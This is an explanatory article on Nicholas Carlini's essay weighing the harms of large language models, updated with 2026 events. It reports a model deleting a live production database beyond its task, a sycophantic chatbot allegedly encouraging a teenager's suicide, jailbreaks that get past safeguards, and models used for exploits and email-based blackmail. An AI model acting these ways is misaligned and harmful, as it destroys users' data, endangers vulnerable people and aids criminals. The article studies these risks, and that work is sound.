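# Nicholas Carlini's essay "Are large language models worth it?"

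## Carlini, the essay and a change of mind about language models

*Are large language models worth it?* is an essay by Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Carlini published it on a personal website on 19 November 2025. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then hold a conversation, write code and act through other software. Carlini asks whether people should build such programs at all, given the harm they already do and may do later, and answers "I don't know". Most of the essay is about harms, with a few paragraphs on benefits near the end.

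The essay began as a keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which brought more than a thousand researchers to Montreal from 7 to 10 October 2025. Carlini spoke on the third day, according to *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), a report by researchers who attended from CNTR, a Brown University centre. COLM's programme page, *Keynotes and Panel*, lists the talk as "Are the harms and risks of LLMs worth it?", which is closer to what Carlini discusses. He had fifty minutes and realised the night before that the talk would take eighty, so he had to cut it. The written version restores some of the cuts and in places gives what he wished he had said.

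About two months before his COLM talk, a cryptographer at the cryptography conference CRYPTO asked Carlini why people who did not make the problem should have to work on it. Carlini admits to having no great counterargument. But he could tell his COLM audience that they had made the problem, because nearly all of them worked on language models.

### Cats, guacamole and the move to Anthropic

Those listeners had reason to expect a different talk. Carlini took a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018 and joined Google Brain, a research group that later merged into Google DeepMind. He was already known for breaking machine-learning systems to show where they fail. In 2016 he and his doctoral supervisor, David Wagner, developed an attack, now named after them, that defeated a popular defence. He continued this kind of work at Google. On a home page from his years there,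 he describes buying expired web domains that popular image collections still pointed to. That gave him control of 0.01% of each collection and the ability to plant false data in any model trained on one. In a 2021 paper, he and ten co-authors recovered hundreds of pieces of training data, including personal information, from OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 just by querying it.

Carlini spent most of this career studying adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model makes a mistake. In his example, an attacker alters a photograph of a cat. A computer stores the photograph as numbers, one or more for each pixel, and the attacker changes only the least significant bits of those numbers. The changes are too small for a person to notice, but they are chosen so that an image-recognition model labels the cat as guacamole.

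Carlini then drops the subject. He asks the audience whether they know anyone who cares about turning cats into guacamole, and says he doesn't either. *Thoughts on COLM 2025*, an attendee's account from UMass, confirms that he opened by acknowledging what people had come to hear and then turned to safety.

He does not regret the years he spent on the problem, though nobody has solved it. In September 2024, the programmer Simon Willison quoted him as estimating that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on it in ten years and made very little progress. Carlini was speaking to people trying to make language models safe, and he told them that their problem was harder. By the time of the keynote, he was spending about half his working time on risks he would once have called science fiction, including that people will use language models to automate attacks on software, or use prompts to get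 past a model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon.

During this period, Carlini also changed employers. In *Career Update* (2025), dated 5 March, he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years because of disagreements over publication. He believed that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of public-relations gloss and legal hedging. He wrote that DeepMind's leadership did not share those beliefs and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He kept the specifics private, so the dispute is hard to judge from outside.

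He had also considered founding a security nonprofit, for which he had potential funders, and applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic for three reasons. Inside a company that trains large models, he could influence their design before release. He thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising others on it. And the decision was easy to reverse, since he could leave after two months without leaving anyone else worse off. He planned to stay for one year but has stayed longer. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), a security podcast, introduced him as being from Anthropic in April 2026. In June, Willison passed on an Axios report that Carlini was one of three Anthropic staff due to meet the US Commerce Department about the export-control dispute that had taken the company's newest models offline.

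### What Carlini got wrong

Eight days after the career announcement, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini called his own talks from roughly 2018 to 2021 "clearly and obviously wrong". In those years he thought language models were toys that might help with a single narrow task, such as translation, but had no general use. Neither GPT-2, its successor GPT-3 nor Google's PaLM changed his mind, though he thought it was cute that PaLM could explain jokes.

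Around 2021 he held this view because he thought that training a program to predict the next word could not produce answers that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He was also fairly certain that such training would not lead a model to build any internal picture of the world, and that its abilities would therefore level off at those of a simple statistical predictor. The prediction about coherence was clearly wrong. The one about an internal picture of the world is harder to judge, because a model's output does not settle how the model produced it. But the conclusion Carlini drew from it, that the models would stop improving early, was certainly wrong. Daily use helped to change his mind. In August 2024 Willison linked to an essay in which Carlini estimated that the models had made him at least 50% faster at programming.

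Carlini concluded that predictions about language models need wide margins of error. As of March 2025, he would not have been surprised if models outdid human experts at most economically useful intellectual work within three to five years, or if after five years they were merely better and cheaper in the ordinary way. He expected something in between. His reason for the wide margins was that nobody knows of a ceiling. Physics explains why a taller tower or a better balloon will never reach the moon, but no comparable law limits language models. The limits people have proposed were assumptions, and models kept passing them. Carlini still believed that something would eventually stop the exponential growth, but said he had no idea what.

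So he asks anyone who believes in a ceiling to write down one specific thing that language models will never do, and to agree to admit error if they do it. His candidates include learning from a handful of examples, surpassing the quality of their training data, and reasoning beyond a fixed number of steps. He considers each of these limits already partly refuted. Models that learned chess from the games of weak players, for instance, went on to play better than any game they had learned from. The remaining candidate is producing new knowledge, which he calls maybe the last barrier he can think of. Models have since done this too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists, among the work the company's newest model did before release, the solution of two open problems in the physics of black holes.

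Margins this wide risk making a forecast impossible to prove wrong. Carlini partly addressed this by saying what he would expect to see under rapid growth and under a plateau. If rapid growth was going to continue, someone should show within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. This is a weak test, because he also wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already done almost exactly this with its model r1, by giving an earlier model hard problems and reinforcing whatever it did when it answered correctly. He gave more useful signs of a plateau, namely investors losing patience and more releases like OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he judged only slightly better than GPT-4.

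### Two futures

In the November essay, Carlini applies the same uncertainty to the question of what to work on. If language models level off within a year or so, with slightly higher test scores but no fundamental change, he would advise against working on the far-out risks, because present models do not threaten human existence. If in two years they can do anything a person can do, in the physical world as well as on a screen, so that they make better lawyers, accountants, nurses, soldiers and construction workers, he thinks the long-term risks, up to human extinction, deserve much more attention. He could not tell the audience which of these would happen, and found that disconcerting.

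He thinks this explains much of the disagreement among people who worry about AI. Those who write about the end of the world expect superhuman machines, while those who focus on present harms often expect progress to stop soon. He ended the talk on the same point, with an appeal that CNTR recorded: "Please be willing to change your mind."

But only the case for long-term work depends on the forecast, because harm that is happening now matters however the forecast turns out. Even that case holds if the danger is delayed since, as Carlini says, a danger twenty years away will still arrive, and some preparation now makes sense.

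For people who cannot tell which future they are in, Carlini recommends writing if-then statements, which are advance commitments to change a view or policy if a stated event occurs. For example, he might write that he supports open release, which lets anyone download and run a model, as long as the models cannot easily help someone produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. Someone who thinks models will never be able to do this loses nothing by making this commitment. If models do become able to, the decision is already made, and nobody has to be argued out of a position under pressure. Carlini had in effect written such a statement about his own job in *Career Update*. He did not expect artificial general intelligence within two or three years, but said that if it looked possible after a year, he should probably rethink the whole decision.

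An if-then statement is useful only if people can tell when its condition has been met. Someone has to decide when help has become "easy", and that requires measurement.

### GPQA and what it measures

Researchers usually compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Carlini uses the example of GPQA, the "Google-Proof Q&A" benchmark, which researchers from New York University, Cohere and Anthropic presented at COLM in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry are written to be hard to answer by searching the web. The best models' score rose from 55% at the time of that presentation to 92% when Carlini wrote his essay.

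The change in errors shows the size of the gain better than the change in correct answers. A model that scores 55% gets 45 questions in a hundred wrong, while one that scores 92% gets 8 wrong. That is about 5.6 times fewer errors, which Carlini rounds to a factor of six. He adds that the best models keep making gains like this, getting 20 to 30% of a new benchmark right when it appears and only 20 to 30% wrong within a year.

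Before giving the scores, he also questions GPQA's construct validity, meaning whether the test measures what people say it measures. He thinks the answer is "definitely not". People cite it as proof of "graduate-level" ability in general, though it covers only three sciences, and only in English. His main objection is that the questions were written for humans. A question that separates a graduate student from a layman does not necessarily separate a strong model from a weak one.

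Carlini still uses the benchmark as a rough measure of change over time. This is reasonable as long as the benchmark measures the same thing throughout, even if that thing is mislabelled. The trend would be misleading if developers had trained their models for this particular kind of question, and a rising score doesn't rule that out.

The human baselines also need some care. Carlini puts non-experts at "like 28%". Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by a firm that tests models independently, lists 34% for skilled non-experts with web access and 65% for experts with doctorates. The firm attributes those numbers to "Diamond", a subset of 198 especially hard questions, but they probably describe a larger set. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a question entered the subset only if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one in three non-experts did.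 On such questions the validators could not have scored as low as 65%, nor the non-experts as high as 34%. The best models of late 2025 scored far above 65% in any case.

GPQA can measure little further progress. By September 2026 the best model in Vals AI's table had scored 95.45% on GPQA Diamond, or nine wrong answers out of 198, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis has since measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

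### Which future, as of December 2026

Scores have risen similarly on harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. When it came out in early 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools. The rise took nearly two years, which is slower than Carlini's rule of thumb, but it started from a much lower score.

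Single tests can mislead, so the overall trend is more informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past data on each of four measures of ability, then checked which curve best predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up, and it credits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

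The plateau Carlini described was to come within "the next year or so", but that year has passed without one. In a study of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, the month of the keynote. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. In March 2025 Carlini had described this kind of feedback, in which models directly drive the development of better models, as a route to extremely fast progress, but thought it somewhat unlikely.

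Models that can do almost anything have not arrived either, though Carlini's two years do not end until the autumn of 2027. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Carlini's description also included nursing and construction work, and the closest thing to these in Anthropic's announcement is "substantial progress on robotics evaluations".

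## Harms from building the models and from ordinary use

Carlini uses a grid from *AI Snake Oil*, a book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, to choose which harms to discuss. The grid separates technology that works from technology that doesn't, and harmless uses from harmful ones. Autocomplete works and is harmless. A chatbot with a repertoire of about five jokes is bad at comedy, but it is harmless too. A program that is supposed to identify criminals from photographs of their faces doesn't work, and it does harm because it doesn't work. Murray, writing for MIT Sloan about a talk by Narayanan, names hiring, lending and criminal justice as fields where people already use tools that don't work. Carlini says he will cover only the remaining category, the harms that arise because language models work.

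The distinction matters because better models should do less harm by failing but may do more harm by succeeding.

But the list goes beyond the stated scope. Carlini attributes accidents to models "making mistakes", and his example is a model that deleted a company's database. A chatbot that agrees with everything has also failed, at least if the user wanted an honest answer. These failures do harm only because the models usually work, since nobody would connect a useless program to a live database or confide in one. Still, including them for that reason stretches "works" to cover almost anything people rely on. Carlini's March 2025 essay *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* is arranged more clearly, with a separate heading for harm from models' weaknesses and limitations.

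### Electricity and chips

Some of the harm comes from building the models. Their makers say they will soon need gigawatts of power. By Carlini's figures, one gigawatt supplies about a million American homes and New York City draws about ten gigawatts, so a 10-gigawatt data centre adds about as much demand to the grid as the whole city.

Carlini argues that data centres raise household electricity bills because the price of power matters little to the companies buying it. He puts power at under 10% of the cost of a data centre. If a data centre costs $100 million, including $10 million for power, doubling the price of power raises the total to $110 million, or 10% more. A household with a monthly bill of $150 would have to pay $300. The company can therefore afford to offer double, and its neighbours then have to pay close to that. Better models would make this worse, because a company that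 earns more from each unit of power can bid even higher.

Data centres affect household electricity bills indirectly. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026) explain how in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review with funding from Google.org. In regions with a competitive wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, and the last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. A data centre adds demand, so the operator needs a more expensive plant, which raises the price. But household bills also cover poles, wires and other fixed costs, which a large new customer helps pay for.

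Which effect is larger depends on how much it costs to serve the new customer. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year to sell a million megawatt-hours, or $100 per megawatt-hour, and a data centre buys another 100,000. If serving the data centre costs $6 million, the average cost falls to about $96. If it costs $15 million, the average rises to about $105.

Carlini writes that electricity bills for some consumers have already more than doubled. This probably overstates the effect of data centres. In *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, McCullough (2026) traced a similar claim by Senator Elizabeth Warren to a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which had risen by 267% in five years at some points on the grid near data centres. Wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a household's bill, which is 30 to 50% of the total. Average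 residential prices rose 42% nationally over five years and 94% in Washington, D.C., the steepest local rise that McCullough lists. Data centres are only one cause of these increases. In Maine, where prices rose 73%, Rivera Rivota and colleagues point to ageing equipment, new transmission lines and storm repairs.

Researchers who try to isolate the effect of data centres on household prices get much smaller numbers, and disagree about whether prices rose at all:

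- Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, describes a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper on 42 utilities. Data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total rise. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more.
- EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) covers a study of the years 2010 to 2024. The effect was larger at investor-owned utilities, and cooperatives showed no increase.
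- *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centres made average retail rates fall modestly between 2015 and 2024.
- Rutgers (2026) found no statistically significant effect on bills at the level of the utility, where rates are actually set.

Two of these studies stop in 2024, so they miss 2025, when residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation. The effect on wholesale prices is also larger. In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15% in northern Virginia. In their preferred scenario, the national increase reaches 12.3% by 2028. Utilities often need a regulator's approval to pass such costs on, so more of the increase may still reach households. Carlini is right that data centres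 push wholesale prices up, but the effect on the average household has so far been small.

Average cost increases also obscure differences between households. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports on a study in which poorer rural households paid a disproportionate share of these costs. Anthropic, Carlini's employer, has said it will cover consumer price increases tied to its data centres. EconoTimes notes that such company announcements don't include before-and-after figures for household bills.

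Language models also take chips and researchers away from other work. Carlini cites an example from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which employees of the Chinese company Baidu who were using AI to look for new drugs had to suspend their research and give up their chips as the company raced to build its answer to ChatGPT. He says people should consider whether they want to make this trade, but does not say it was a bad one. We can't tell from this one case whether it was, since nobody knows what the drug research would have produced.

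### Accidents

Carlini uses "accidents" to mean harm from mundane mistakes, as opposed to harm from a model that consistently acts towards a harmful end. In his example, a programmer lets a model write code, doesn't check the result, and connects the model to the company's live production database. The model gets stuck, tries to revert its changes and deletes the database. Carlini gives neither the company nor the date, so the example shows how such an accident happens but not how common it is. He thinks accidents are still fairly rare because many sectors hardly use the models yet, and he expects more. The linguist Emily Bender advises against connecting a "random text generator" to anything that interacts with the physical world. Carlini would not go quite that far, but he would keep models away from any critical system.

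The March essay explains why companies might use a model for work it cannot do. A person whose job is too hard will usually say so and then learn, but a model goes ahead with no sign that it is failing. It is also cheap and always available, so an employer may choose it even where a person would do better. Landlords and employers already use models to screen applicants, and the people they reject cannot find out why. Carlini worries more about a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people than about one failure that costs billions, which companies will presumably guard against. Few victims would bother to pursue a loss of a few dollars. Better models should make fewer mistakes per task, but the total can still rise if people give them many more tasks.

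Some alleged mistakes have now led to lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company on 14 October 2026. The complaints cite dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and Iowa's has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### Sycophancy and the Raine lawsuit

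Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. Training probably contributes to it, because developers reward models like ChatGPT for answers that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to make it more personable. For one weekend users could get it to agree with just about anything, and Carlini calls it the most sycophantic model anyone had seen. OpenAI then withdrew the update and published an account of what had gone wrong. In talks over the following months, Carlini would end the story by remarking that one could imagine how this might go very wrong, but at COLM he went on to describe a death.

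Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself and discouraged him from a step that might have alerted someone. They also allege that OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

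Carlini calls the evidence "pretty damning" and says a flat refusal would have been better than what the model wrote. His evidence was the parents' complaint, which gives only their side of the case. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is responsible for the death, according to an NBC News report of 26 November 2025 cited in the UMass account of the conference.

On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and access to emergency services. Carlini accepts that the model behaves safely in nearly all such conversations, but says this is not enough when millions of vulnerable people use it. If a million people each had one such conversation and the model handled 99.9% of them well, it would still fail a thousand people.

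The case was still at an early stage in the summer of 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge joined it with 12 similar suits in January so they could share evidence and legal rulings. In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Cases involving four more people followed in October, and the group behind those cases expects them to join the same proceeding.

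The attorneys general instead mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. A state that sues over false claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

Hearing about the lawsuits changed how Jaechul Roh, who wrote the UMass account, thought about safety. He had come to COLM to present work on jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safeguards. He came away thinking that researchers should pay more attention to long, ordinary interactions that gradually influence a person's decisions, emotions or beliefs. The scenarios often discussed, in which a user asks for something plainly forbidden, such as how to build a bomb, may not be the most common or realistic ones, he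 thought. Gradual harm is also a harder technical problem, because a filter that checks one answer at a time can miss harm that builds up over months, and the user is now the person it has to protect.

### From choosing what people read to writing it

Carlini also worries about a model that tells everyone the same thing, unlike a sycophantic model, which tells each user something different. He begins with the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, in which, according to the chairman of a UN fact-finding mission, social media played a "determining role". A social media company chooses which posts to spread but relies on other people to write them, whereas a language model's developer could use the model to write one narrative and put it in front of millions of people.

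Something like this has happened with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. When users asked for its view on Israel and Palestine, Grok searched the internet for Musk's position and repeated it. Its developers said they had not intended this and had fixed it. If an owner's opinion can reach users by accident, an owner could presumably arrange it on purpose. The episode doesn't show that Grok changed anyone's mind, and users who dislike one company's model can still switch to another. Carlini worries about what would happen if Grok had far more users, or if OpenAI or Anthropic did the same.

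The March essay applies the idea to political power. Every ruler needs the cooperation of some part of the population, which Carlini puts at roughly a plurality in a democracy and often 10 to 20% in an autocracy. These people enforce the law, keep track of money and watch the ruler's opponents, and they can refuse or talk to the press. If models did most of this work, a ruler would need far fewer people. Carlini says the subject is well outside his field and takes it no further. This harm fits his stated scope better than the deleted database does, because it depends on the models doing their work well.

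### Jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of a "white collar blood bath". Carlini thinks models are less likely to eliminate whole professions than to take over 90% of the work in many of them. If models did 90% of the work at a firm with 100 employees, the firm could keep everyone and do ten times as much, or keep ten people and do the same amount as before. He expects firms to cut staff because they care about the next quarter's profits. He dismisses the objection that firms need junior engineers to have senior ones later, saying nobody rewards a company for planning that far ahead. In March he gave the example of banks, which make callers go through ten levels of automated menus because this is cheaper than answering the phone.

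This assumes that firms gain little by doing more. A firm has a reason to keep its staff if lower costs bring in many new customers, or if a competitor can win customers with a better product.

Carlini argues that many people who lost their jobs to machines in the past could not find others. He accepts the common reply that displaced workers found new jobs, but only for the population as a whole in the long run. He adds that the long run may also be different this time, because a company has to train each new employee but can make a million copies of a model that can do the job.

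Carlini also expects the money to go to fewer people. An Uber driver gets part of each fare, while Waymo keeps the whole fare from its driverless cars. Waymo's weekly trips grew from 10,000 to 150,000 in the year to November 2024, and he estimated that even at that pace it would need at least three more years to overtake Uber.

In March 2025 Carlini estimated at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years, unless legislators or society intervened. With a labour force of about 170 million, that would mean some 17 million people out of work. He did not say it was likely, so lower unemployment in 2030 would not prove him wrong.

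Carlini thought the models of early 2025 could already displace many workers. He wrote that artists, copy-editors and translators were being hit hard, but gave no figures for them. Firms can also cut jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, which would probably hurt people looking for a first job the most.

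## Misuse and misalignment

The argument about jobs also applies to crime. Many harms are rare because they require skilled labour, which is expensive, and because most people refuse to cause them. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini argues that a language model removes both limits, even if it is no better than a human expert.

Carlini's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into giving up money or a password. Most phishing messages are crude and go out to huge numbers of people. A convincing one, which seems to come from the victim's boss or bank, takes a person hours or days of research, so attackers save it for people with a lot to lose. A model can do that research in minutes at a fraction of the cost. Most people also aren't ruthless enough to cheat pensioners out of their savings, whereas a model has no conscience to stop it from doing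 so.

The point about refusal is weaker than the point about cost, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Carlini replies that people can use jailbreaks, and that models would be easy to deceive even if jailbreaks stopped working. A model usually has no information about the person asking, so it can't distinguish a programmer who wants to fix a flaw from a thief who wants to exploit it. Refusing every question that might help a criminal would also rule out ordinary ones, such as how to encrypt a hard drive.

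### Blackmail

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. If an obscure program has 500 users, each worth $1 to a criminal, and finding a flaw in it costs $1,000, the criminal loses $500. If a model cuts the cost to $50, the criminal makes $450.

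The researchers tried this on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of which had severe flaws. Only one developer replied to their warnings.

The formula also explains why most ransomware treats every victim alike. Ransomware encrypts the files on a computer, and the attacker demands payment to restore them. Other information on the computer might be worth more to the attacker, but a person used to have to find it. In the November essay, Carlini suggests that a model could read every file and write a blackmail letter tailored to the victim, for example about an affair or a lie on a CV. Few people have done any one of these things, but he thinks everyone has something to hide. Willison (2025) quoted this passage on his blog the next day.

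To test the idea, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. Without further help, the model identified one man's affair with a colleague. Analyzing the whole collection this way would cost several thousand dollars, which is too much for an attack on ordinary people. But prices were falling fast. GPT-4o mini found passwords in the same emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

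Carlini adds that recent malware has begun to do "exactly this", but he doesn't name any. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a criminal used Claude to build a large extortion scheme that would once have needed a team. The case fits the argument about cost, but it doesn't show that the threats were personal.

### Mass surveillance

Carlini describes how surveillance has become cheaper in stages. In 1900, a government that wanted to follow one dissident needed a team of people on the street. By the 1950s one person could listen to many telephone lines, and by the 2000s one person at a desk could track almost anyone. But people still have to make sense of the information collected, and employing them is expensive. If a model did this work, a government or company could watch everybody.

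Refusal matters more here than in phishing, because a state that runs its own model can leave out the safeguards a commercial developer adds. The model will then do work a human analyst might have refused. Carlini also worries that a government could enforce every petty law, since nearly everyone has driven too fast or left a coffee cup on a park table.

Models make mistakes, but Carlini doubts that people in power would mind if a system wrongly flagged one person in a few thousand. In a country of 300 million, one in 3,000 is 100,000 people. As evidence that governments want such systems, he points out that in March 2025 the US government had just said it would use AI to look for "pro-Hamas" students to deport. The announcement shows what officials intended, but not whether the plan worked.

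### CyberGym and the value of thirty tries

Attackers can also use models to find flaws in software. The most valuable kind is a zero-day vulnerability, which the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. In the November essay, Carlini says attackers used to have three options. They could pay an expert to find a zero-day, reuse a flaw someone else had found, or run a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random inputs until something breaks. Models are now a fourth option, somewhere between the fuzzer and the expert.

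His evidence is a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 real flaws that developers had already repaired in 188 software projects. In the main task, a model gets the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw in that code but not in the repaired version. Carlini describes the task as identifying bugs, but the description contains much of what an attacker would have to find. GPT-4.1 solved 9.4% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it.

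Carlini reports that the best model scored about 13% when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 66% with thirty tries at each task. These figures aren't comparable, because the first is for a single try, and it isn't enough to work out a thirty-try score. If the older model had a 13% chance on every task and its tries were independent, it would solve 1 − 0.87³⁰, or about 98%, of the tasks with thirty tries at each, far more than the newer model.

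The calculation goes wrong because some tasks are much harder than others. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each try has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in thirty tries. On a task where its chance is one in a thousand, thirty tries give it only a 3% chance. Tries also aren't fully independent, since a model that misreads a piece of code once may well misread it again.

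Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% on a single try, with a limit of $2 per task. The best score when the benchmark came out was 11.9%, so Sonnet 4.5's single-try score was about 2.4 times as high, not five times. Anthropic also lifted the spending limit for the thirty tries, so repetition doesn't explain all of the rise from 28.9% to 66.7%.

The higher score is still the more relevant one for security. An attacker needs only one success, can usually tell when an attack has worked, and can try thirty times for about $45. The higher score is less relevant for flaws that no program can check for. In the study of browser extensions, people had to examine all 54 reports, and 35 were wrong.

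### Carlini's 2026 work and Project Glasswing

In November 2025 Carlini expected that models would "soon" find and exploit zero-days, and models had already begun to find them. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, a model first found one in 2024, and the reported numbers stayed in single or double digits for most of 2025. Wang and colleagues confirmed 34 zero-days, 25 of them found by running two OpenAI models on the latest versions of 431 projects.

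In May 2025, Carlini and his co-authors wrote that models were not yet good at finding zero-days in popular software. Nine months later, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced that they had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 severe zero-days in open-source software, some of them decades old. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini also co-wrote, then reported 22 flaws that the same model had found in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them severe, equal to almost a fifth of the severe flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

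Carlini presented some of this work at a security conference that spring. *fun toys* (rob137, 2026), a blog post about the talk, reports that one of his examples was a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2003. In March 2025, Carlini had declined to discuss models that could find zero-days in the Linux kernel because the danger was too obvious to need an argument. Such a model existed about a year later.

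On a podcast at about the same time, Carlini said the models were better vulnerability researchers than he was. He thought he would still beat a model on 300 lines of self-contained code, but he couldn't read every file in the kernel. So even here the models' advantage came from how much work they can do, as he had argued about phishing.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand severe flaws. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. Human reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752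 of the flaws that the model had rated severe in those projects and found that 91% were real and 62% were severe.

Repairs were much slower. Open-source developers had fixed 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then. The company pointed out that many reports were recent, but admitted that developers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

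The gap had widened by November. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 reported findings from Anthropic, of which 217 were marked as fixed and 1,654 were duplicates. The count of fixes must be incomplete, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

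An unrepaired flaw is dangerous only if an attacker finds it too. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting two. That is reassuring so far, though Anthropic expects other companies to have equally capable models soon. Models may also get better at repairs. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers the whole process from finding a flaw to fixing it. At the conference, Carlini said defenders would probably win in the end, partly by rewriting software in safer programming languages. But he compared the transition to the Industrial Revolution, which was hard on the people who lived through it.

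### Debuggers, uranium and biological weapons

Carlini had already thought about when a tool becomes dangerous enough to restrict. Some people use debuggers, which are tools for examining a program as it runs, to build attacks. Carlini doesn't blame the debugger, and he would never restrict debuggers or hammers. But although uranium is also just a tool, he wouldn't let people enrich it in their garages, because the possible harm is too great. So calling a language model a tool doesn't settle whether to restrict it. In November 2025 models still felt like tools to him, but he thought it would be irresponsible to promise never to class them with weapons.

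Whether to restrict a model should depend on the possible harm, how much the model adds to what people can already do, and how the restriction would affect everyone else. Libraries also contain dangerous knowledge. Keeping enriched uranium out of people's homes affects almost no one, but more than a billion people use AI, mostly for harmless things. This is a reason to block particular uses and leave the rest of the model available. Anthropic and OpenAI already run filters that look for attempts to make biological weapons. Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview because it was too good at the kind of work Carlini had in mind when he compared models to debuggers.

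Carlini would group a model with uranium if, for example, it could guide an untrained person with access to a laboratory through making a pandemic virus. He has heard that specialists can probably make one already. Society relies on anyone with enough training to do so having also learned why they shouldn't. A model could give someone the ability without the years of training. But in March 2025, Carlini accepted a finding by the research organisation RAND that the models of the time gave no more help with this than the internet did.

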